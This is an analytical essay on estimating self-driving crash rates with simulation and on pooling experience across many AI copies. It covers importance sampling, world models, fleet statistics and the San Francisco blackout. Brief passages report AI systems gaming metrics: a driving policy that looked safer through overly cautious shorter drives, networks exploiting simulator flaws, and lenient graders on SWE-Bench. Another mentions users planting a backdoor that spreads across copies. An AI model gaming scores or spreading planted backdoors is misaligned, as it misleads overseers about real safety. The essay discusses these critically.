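| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
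| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln running open-source driving software. It drove on empty tracks while a computer fed it virtual traffic, so any crashes were with simulated vehicles. The figures for ordinary testing on those tracks are calculations of how much testing would be needed, and nobody drove those tests.

In the hostile traffic on the 400-meter highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. Some crashes had much larger weights than others, which removed about nine-tenths of the potential gain. Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million ordinary drives for comparison, and the weighted results matched those drives on crash rate, type and severity. The hostile traffic also worked on a second simulated car without retraining, which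 helps to justify the effort of learning it.

One variant trained the network on drives that its own latest strategy had produced, and it failed in the way the debris example suggests. The finished test underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, which seemed to show progress.

### Generated driving worlds

Newer simulators generate the scenes themselves. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the car's actions. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D scenes. It produces camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with lasers. Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had not yielded.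 Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. When Waymo made its announcement, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver on real roads and billions in simulation. Waymo says the generated scenes prepare its cars for rare events, but the announcement gives no measurement of how much they improve driving on real roads.

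One of its examples was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Two months later, a Waymo detected flood water and kept going, which led to the flood recall. A developer's ability to generate a flood is no evidence that its cars respond to one correctly. The incident doesn't show that training on generated floods fails, however, since the announcement does not mention such training.

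Some systems trained in learned simulators control real vehicles. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes networks that developers have used in a driver-assistance product, although the study covers only steering. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving network trained on 100,000 imagined three-second episodes, refined in a conventional simulator and installed on a small guided vehicle. Both show that transfer is possible, but neither measures how much simulated training reduces the crash rate.

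Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, gave up realistic images to gain speed. Their simulator draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes and computes 50,000 steps of driving per second on one graphics processor. The same network drives every vehicle, so the traffic changes as the network improves and keeps producing encounters that are rare in recordings of human drivers. Training has three stages:

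- A small "teacher" network, which receives the exact positions of everything nearby, learns by trial and error.
- A larger "student" network learns to imitate the teacher from images of the boxes.
- The researchers retrain only the part of the student that processes images, so that it can use real camera data.

In a photorealistic simulator, the student averaged a driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. Its lead was much larger on routes of medium difficulty, where it scored 51.9 to the other network's 34.6. But on the most extreme routes, which matter most here, it scored only 21.6, while the network trained on human driving scored 32.5. These results come from benchmarks, not from driving on roads.

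Generated crashes may also be unrealistic. People who see a crash coming usually brake or swerve, but according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulators often leave out these reactions, which makes their collisions too aggressive. The paper's system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) instead penalizes simulated traffic for departing too far from normal behavior while it searches for failures.

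### Situations nobody modeled

Importance sampling corrects for the frequencies that the tester chose, but not for mistakes in the original p(x). If a simulator makes a dangerous maneuver five times rarer than it is on the road, the estimated rate of crashes from that maneuver will be five times too low, however many trials the tester runs. Such mistakes are plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that a bell curve considerably understates extreme driving behavior. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates agree on average with ordinary runs of the same simulator.

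Weighting also cannot add a kind of situation that the simulator lacks. A standard scheme divides a road scene into six layers, and Feng and colleagues mainly modeled two, road geometry and moving objects. The others include temporary changes to the road and environmental conditions. A flooded street or a lane closed with cones falls outside the modeled layers, so adding more hostile traffic would not have shown how a car handles either one. Feng and colleagues think that their method could cover these layers too if someone collected enough data on them.

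A small gap in the situations a simulator models can be serious. Suppose a car never has a fatal crash in any modeled situation, but encounters an unmodeled situation every 100,000 miles, and one in a thousand of those encounters kills someone. Its simulated death rate is zero, but its real death rate is one per 100 million miles, about the same as for human drivers.

Supporters of simulation can reply that engineers can expand a simulator's range. After the collisions with the towed pickup, engineers could recreate the scene and vary the pickup's angle and speed in thousands of ways. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they reveal new kinds of trouble sooner. *ReSim* (2025) combines several sources of data because developers can't collect a wide range of hazardous driving on real roads. Waymo's model can turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations.

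This reply is convincing if the aim is to find failures, since one discovery can lead engineers to a family of related problems, but less so if the aim is to measure a crash rate. An engineer can ask for an elephant, but nobody knows how often a robotaxi meets one, and without p(x) the engineer can't calculate the weight. Engineers also have to think of a situation before they can ask for it.

A developer could test the simulator's range by freezing the simulator on a certain date and comparing the situations it produces with the fleet's later incidents and near misses. The test should count only situations the simulator produces without special prompting, because a model that can generate almost anything on request would pass too easily. If 300 independent incidents in a row were of kinds the simulator had produced, the developer could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than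 1% of incidents fall outside the simulator's range.

The frequencies need a separate test. Before entering a new city, the developer could publish the simulator's forecast of minor crashes there, then compare it with the same software's actual record. Minor crashes are common enough to test the forecast within a reasonable time. An accurate forecast would still be only indirect evidence about deaths, which may come from different situations.

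### Training in a simulator and testing with it

Wrong frequencies do much less harm in training. A developer can show a network a thousand floods for every real one, without reweighting the examples, as long as the network learns the right response and does not become too cautious elsewhere. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that a search for failures can still work well when the model of ordinary traffic is inaccurate.

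A network trained in simulation may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated tires grip too well, for instance, it may learn to brake too late. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that actions learned this way can look optimal in the simulator and fail in reality. A better score can mislead in other ways. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one driving system appeared to become safer after changes meant to prepare it for real vehicles, but most of the gain came from shorter, more cautious drives rather than from greater skill at avoiding danger.

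Suppose that 80% of a car's crash risk comes from situations the simulator can produce, and that training in the simulator eliminates that risk. The car then crashes a fifth as often on the road. But it never crashes in the simulator, so more simulated miles can't reveal anything about the remaining risk. Testing the car on scenes kept out of training would show whether it had merely memorized the training scenes, but the held-out scenes come from the same simulator and have the same gaps.

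Simulation could still shorten a road test by giving an assessor good reason to be more confident in the car beforehand. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets its safety goal, rather than 50%, needs 69 million failure-free miles instead of 273 million. To justify the higher confidence, the assessor would need a record of earlier cars whose simulated results had correctly predicted their safety on the road.

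## What pooling achieves for many AI copies

A developer who can't simulate the missing situations can still gather more real experience by running many copies of a system at once. If N copies each work for a time T, they make N times as many observations as one copy would in that time, and in principle a lesson that one copy learns can be shared with all the others. By contrast, a human driver who narrowly avoids a freak accident may tell a few friends, but other drivers don't learn from it.

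Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern neural networks, considers pooling a huge advantage of digital minds over biological ones. MIT Sloan quotes him telling an audience that when one model learns something, "all the others know it". In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he describes thousands of identical agents that study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to teach one another, which he calls slow and painful. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), he writes that the copies are "millions of times" better than people at sharing information.

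Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the economic version of the argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He complains that language models do not improve on the job as employees do. Once they can, he expects copies in every occupation to pool what they learn, so that in effect one AI learns every job. He thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent even without better algorithms. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company whose central AI sends out specialized copies of itself and then absorbs what they learn, though he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes such firms.

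### A million copies

Under ideal conditions, N pooled copies that each make T observations work like a single learner with NT observations. This requires that the copies meet situations independently, that one encounter is enough to learn from, that every lesson reaches every copy at once, and that the world does not change. The coverage law then implies that, under a Zipf rule with tail exponent a, their unseen probability is lower than a lone copy's by a factor of N^(a/(1+a)).

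Suppose that each copy handles 100 situations a day for 100 days.

| Tail exponent a | Unseen probability for one copy alone | Unseen probability with a million copies pooled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69% | 0.0007% | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.044% | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 48% | 14% | 3.5-fold |

Pooling works best when the list of kinds is finite and no kind is much rarer than the rest. With a million equally likely kinds, a copy working alone would still not have seen 99% of them after 100 days, while the pool would almost certainly have seen them all. With a very heavy tail, a million times as much experience still leaves the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind at more than a quarter of what it was.

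Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to add less. He asks whether the millionth is likely to see something very important that the other 999,999 missed. In the example above, the millionth copy has met an average of 0.07 kinds that no other copy has met if a = 1, so about one copy in 14 has anything unique to contribute. The average is 4.4 kinds if a = 0.5 and about 1,400 if a = 0.1. Patel guesses that the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies, as they do here. These counts don't measure severity, so they don't show whether the extra kinds are very important.

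The same formula applies to competition between AI companies. In the December essay Patel expected no company to pull far ahead, but in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he argues that the returns to being ahead will accelerate, because the best model attracts the most work and so learns the most. A company with ten times as many copies as its rival has an unseen probability 3.2 times lower if a = 1, but only 1.2 times lower if a = 0.1. A very heavy tail therefore limits the leader's advantage in coverage. Patel also expects customers to find it hard to leave a model that has learned their business, an advantage that doesn't depend on the tail.

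### Safer copies and more first encounters

Each copy becomes safer as the pool grows, but the fleet runs into more situations that no copy has met before. The number of these first encounters per day is the number of situations the fleet handles per day multiplied by the unseen probability. The fleet handles situations in proportion to N, and the unseen probability falls more slowly than 1/N, so first encounters rise as N^(1/(1+a)).

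| Tail exponent a | First encounters per day, one copy alone | First encounters per day, a million copies pooled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 690 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 44,000 | 10,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 48 | 14 million | 285,000-fold |

Suppose that a = 1 and that one first encounter in a thousand ends in a serious failure. A copy working alone would have such a failure about once every four years, while a member of the pool would have one about every 4,000 years. The fleet as a whole would still have two every three days. An engineer looking at the risk per copy would rightly see a great success, even though newspaper readers would see a strange new accident several times a week.

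Pooling still helps, because a million copies that shared nothing would have 690,000 encounters a day that were new to the copy involved. With a fleet of fixed size, first encounters also become less frequent over time. If a = 1, their daily number halves each time the fleet's total experience quadruples. But if a company keeps doubling its fleet, and its total experience doubles too, the daily number rises by about 41% with each doubling. Koopman attributes the growing concern about robotaxis to expansion, because more vehicles in more cities meet more unusual situations.

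### When copies see the same thing

The calculations so far assume that each copy's experience is independent of the others'. But a thousand robotaxis in one city share the same weather, roadworks and football crowds, so they learn less than a thousand spread around the world would.

For estimating an average, such as a failure rate, we can calculate how much less. Let each copy's result have variance σ², and let any two results have correlation r. The average over m copies then has variance σ²(1 + (m−1)r)/m. An average over independent copies would have the same variance if their number were

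m / (1 + (m−1)r).

This is the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.01, which most people would consider negligible, 1,000 copies count as about 91.

| Number of copies | Effective number if r = 0.001 | Effective number if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 1 million | 999 | 100 |

For rare failures, r is roughly the chance that a second copy fails when the first one does. If r is 0.01 and there are 1,000 copies, about ten others fail whenever one does. Failures therefore come in groups of about 11, so the effective number of copies is about 1,000 divided by 11, or 91. However many copies a company adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

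Running the fleet for longer, or in other places, gets around this limit. If conditions on different days are independent, 100 days with 1,000 copies count as about 9,100 independent copy-days. Adding 99,000 copies on a single day would raise the effective number only from 91 to 100. The formula does not apply exactly to coverage, since two cars in the same rainstorm may still meet different unusual situations. But the same reasoning holds, so a company that wants to find new kinds of situation should spread its copies across days and places.

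Correlation can also make a clean record misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why one failure may make the next more likely. For instance, a car may enter difficult conditions and stay in them, or an error may corrupt the software's internal state. They use a model with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure follows another failure.

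Suppose a program fails on one run in 1,000 overall, but its failures come in unbroken streaks averaging 1,000 runs. A new streak starts about once in a million runs. The chance of 10,000 runs in a row without a failure is then about 99%, compared with less than 0.005% if the failures were independent. Seeing no failures in those 10,000 runs is therefore almost no evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000.

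Salako and Zhao add such doubts about independence to conservative Bayesian inference. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in some cases a record without failures supports less confidence than a record with a few. This is because a few isolated failures suggest that the system recovers quickly, while a perfect record may mean that the tests never included the conditions in which it fails. They also find that if an assessor starts out with too little confidence in a system, good test results eventually reduce that confidence further. Their model follows one system through successive runs, but a fleet's record may also leave out the conditions that cause failures, for example if the fleet has spent a year in good weather.

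### The San Francisco blackout

During a widespread power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and held up traffic across the city, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. The article says Waymo had not trained its cars for a citywide outage, but it gives no explanation from the company.

Koopman said that a car that knows how to stop at one dead traffic light has met only the minimum requirement. It is harder to cope when all the lights go out. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 may each block an intersection during an emergency. If each car instead had a 98% chance of coping at each dark intersection and had to cross ten, about 180 cars would get into trouble.

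People make plenty of mistakes in a blackout too, but they don't all make the same ones. Koopman argues that computer drivers all react in the same way. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many components fail at once.

The average number of failures doesn't reveal this danger. If a city has 1,000 cars that each break down on one day in a thousand, the average is one breakdown a day, whether or not the breakdowns are independent. If they are independent, ten or more cars break down on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all have a common cause, no car breaks down for years and then all 1,000 do at once, which is much harder for the city to deal with than one stalled car a day.

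Remote assistance has the same weakness. Suppose that each of the 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, so that on average ten need it at once. If the requests are independent, 20 assistants are enough about 99.8% of the time. In a blackout, all 1,000 cars may need help at once. If each request takes two minutes, the last car waits more than an hour and a half. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes that their fleets have not yet experienced.

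He also proposes a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise American airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal can expose mistakes that nobody thought to simulate, such as a wrong phone number for a hospital.

During the blackout, hundreds of cars could record hundreds of dark intersections, which is useful for learning how to cross one. But they all recorded the same blackout, with one pattern of traffic and one response from the company's staff, so more copies would not have provided much more experience of the blackout as a whole.

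### Blind spots that all copies share

Identical copies can have different experiences, but they start with the same weaknesses. If the software mistakes a certain kind of roadwork for open road, every copy makes that error, and none can correct the others.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a company takes the majority answer of three copies. If the copies' errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so voting doesn't help. If half of each copy's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more copies could not bring that below 5%, because they would all still make the shared errors.

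Using models from different companies may help only a little. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds and thinks they are quite similar because companies train them on roughly the same data. He gives no figure for how often they make the same mistakes, which an operator would need to know.

Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse once they learn from their own experience. But pooling works against diversity, since it aims to give every copy the same knowledge. A company that merges all its copies every night gets the best coverage of rare cases, but no copy can then give an independent second opinion. It might do better to share the record of each rare case with several separately trained models, which could learn different things from it.

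### What more copies cannot speed up

A million cars driven for a year go through only one Halloween. Koopman's examples of local knowledge for drivers include Halloween and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. A large fleet encounters many versions of such a day at once, but if something goes wrong, its developers have to wait a year to find out whether the correction works.

Adding copies does not shorten the wait for an event that affects everyone at the same time. If a certain kind of worldwide disruption happens once a decade on average, the chance of seeing one within a year is 9.5%, whether there is one copy or a million. Reaching a 95% chance takes 30 years. A fleet can make up for a short history by covering more places, but only if events in those places happen independently. For example, if each city independently has a major blackout once a decade on average, a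 fleet that works in 100 cities will see about ten a year.

Consequences that are slow to appear can be a worse problem. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the examples of building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years. A thousand copies can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, but nobody can replay an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered.

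If a million copies each give one piece of financial advice a day, and a flaw in the advice does visible damage only after five years, they will have repeated the flaw about 1.8 billion times before the first bad result appears. Adding copies increases the number of mistakes without revealing the flaw any sooner. The copies can try different approaches in parallel, so that each round of experiments yields more information. But if each round takes a year and depends on the results of the last, ten rounds still take ten years.

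Reed (2026) builds a broader argument on this in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks that an AI needs practice on real problems to become good at most things, and that this practice happens in "serial time", one step after another. An AI that improved itself inside a data center would get better at its tests, but not necessarily at the work. He argues that some of the information it needs does not exist until customers and competitors react to what it does. He admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. It is also unclear how much of the practice has to be slow in many jobs. A consultant, for example, can learn to analyze accounts much faster than to turn a company around.

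Patel suggests that a system might shorten the wait by practicing in a simulation it builds itself. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. The program plays through dozens of simulated steps for every real one. He calls the idea speculative for ordinary work, because simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

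### When the world changes

Past experience also loses value as the world changes. Cities rebuild roads, manufacturers release new vehicles, and users ask new things of language models. Novikov proves that in his model, a learner that never forgets can't get worse while conditions stay the same. So if a fleet's coverage falls, either it has forgotten something or its environment has changed.

We can estimate how much coverage a steadily changing world allows. Suppose that a fraction δ of all kinds of situation go out of date each year, and that a new kind with the same probability takes the place of each. Let R be the number of situations that the whole fleet handles in a year. In the long run, the chance that nobody has yet met the current version of a kind with probability p is

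δ / (δ + pR).

This has the same form as the formula for forgetting. Kinds that come up much more often than they change are nearly always familiar, and those that come up much less often than they change are nearly always new.

Suppose 10% of kinds change each year and each copy still handles 100 situations a day. If a = 1, the unseen probability stops falling at about 0.2% for a copy working alone, however many years it works, and at about 0.0002% for a million pooled copies. If a = 0.1, the limits are 37% for the lone copy and 11% for the pool. After a decade or so, further years bring little improvement, but extra copies still help because they meet the new kinds sooner.

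This assumes that kinds change one at a time. A new traffic law or a new type of emergency vehicle can make every copy out of date at once. A large fleet will gather examples quickly, but it will also make the same mistake in many places before the first lesson arrives. Old lessons can also do harm, since a copy may recognize a familiar situation and respond in a way that is no longer right.

### Recognizing and labeling the case

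Before copies can share a case, a person or a system has to notice that it was unusual and work out the right response. For example, a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting the closure records that stretch of road as ordinary.

If copies overlook cases at random, the loss is moderate. When they recognize only one new case in ten, the pool has the coverage of a fleet a tenth of the size. The unseen probability is then 3.2 times as high if a = 1, and 1.2 times as high if a = 0.1.

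The damage is much greater if every copy overlooks the same kinds of situation. Suppose kinds that no copy ever recognizes make up 0.1% of all situations, in addition to the unseen probability in the first example. If a = 1, a copy working alone lacks the right response in about 0.79% of situations, and a pool of a million lacks it in about 0.1%. Pooling reduces the problem eightfold instead of a thousandfold, and adding more copies will not help.

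Labels can also be wrong. Reed cites a comparison on SWE-Bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software, where the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that an automatic grader accepted. Copies that learned from such a grader would share many bad lessons as well as good ones.

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or a thumbs down. That rating would show whether the week went well, but not which of the AI's many decisions made the difference. The AI could handle an unusual case badly and still get a thumbs up because the rest of the week went well.

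### What one copy knows and what all of them know

Novikov defines two measures of a group's experience: the probability that at least one member has mastered the next situation, and the probability that every member has. Without sharing, the two probabilities can differ greatly. The table uses the earlier example of a million copies that have each handled 10,000 situations, with the same assumption that one encounter is enough for mastery.

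| Tail exponent a | Situations of a kind that no copy has met | Situations of a kind that a typical copy has not met | Situations of a kind that at least one copy has not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.69% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.044% | 4.4% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 48% | 65% |

About 63% of the copies have met a kind of situation with a probability of one in 10,000. It would have to be about 14 times more common for us to expect all but one of the million copies to have met it. Sharing can at most give every copy the experience of the whole group, in which case the figures for situations that no copy has met would apply to each copy.

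Pooling rare experience is harder than Hinton's description suggests. If all the copies start from the same weights and each makes one small update, averaging the changes has the same effect as training one network on all the data. But if only one copy in a million has seen a rare case, its change counts for a millionth of the average, and the other copies barely learn from it. Liu and Feng describe this problem of routine data drowning out the rare signal.

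Systems that already learn from their users avoid the problem by learning the same thing from everyone. Patel's example is the coding tool Cursor, whose model predicts which edits programmers will accept and learns from more than 400 million requests a day. No product he knows of learns different things from different users this way, because one session contains too little data for current training methods. Today's pooling therefore works better for lessons that many copies share than for the long tail, where few copies share each lesson.

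Better methods may change that. Patel describes one called on-policy self-distillation. A copy that has worked through a long session makes different predictions from a fresh copy because it can draw on the whole session. The method trains the fresh copy to match the experienced one, so the fresh copy learns the lesson without memorizing the transcript. Companies could also pass on a rare case as a written note or a targeted correction. Patel expects that merging many separately trained copies into one model will be harder than updating a single copy, but that developers will eventually manage it.

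Lessons also have to be shared quickly, especially in a large fleet. A fleet that handles 100 million situations a day meets a one-in-ten-million case about ten times a day. Waymo took nine days to begin sending out its fix for the towed pickup. During a delay that long, the fleet would meet the case about 90 more times. A fleet ten times larger would have to share lessons ten times faster to keep the number of repeats the same.

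Faster sharing also spreads bad lessons faster. Patel asks how a company could stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden instruction that would then spread from one copy to all the others. Even without an attacker, a correction can break something else, as Waymo's August 2025 update did with school buses. Checking each lesson before sharing it takes time, during which the fleet keeps repeating the original mistake.

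Better sharing can therefore remove delays, lost reports and differences between what individual copies know. But it can't supply a lesson that no copy has, whether because the situation is new to the whole fleet or because every copy has the same blind spot. The copies also still have to wait for next year's events and for the results of decisions that take five years to go wrong.
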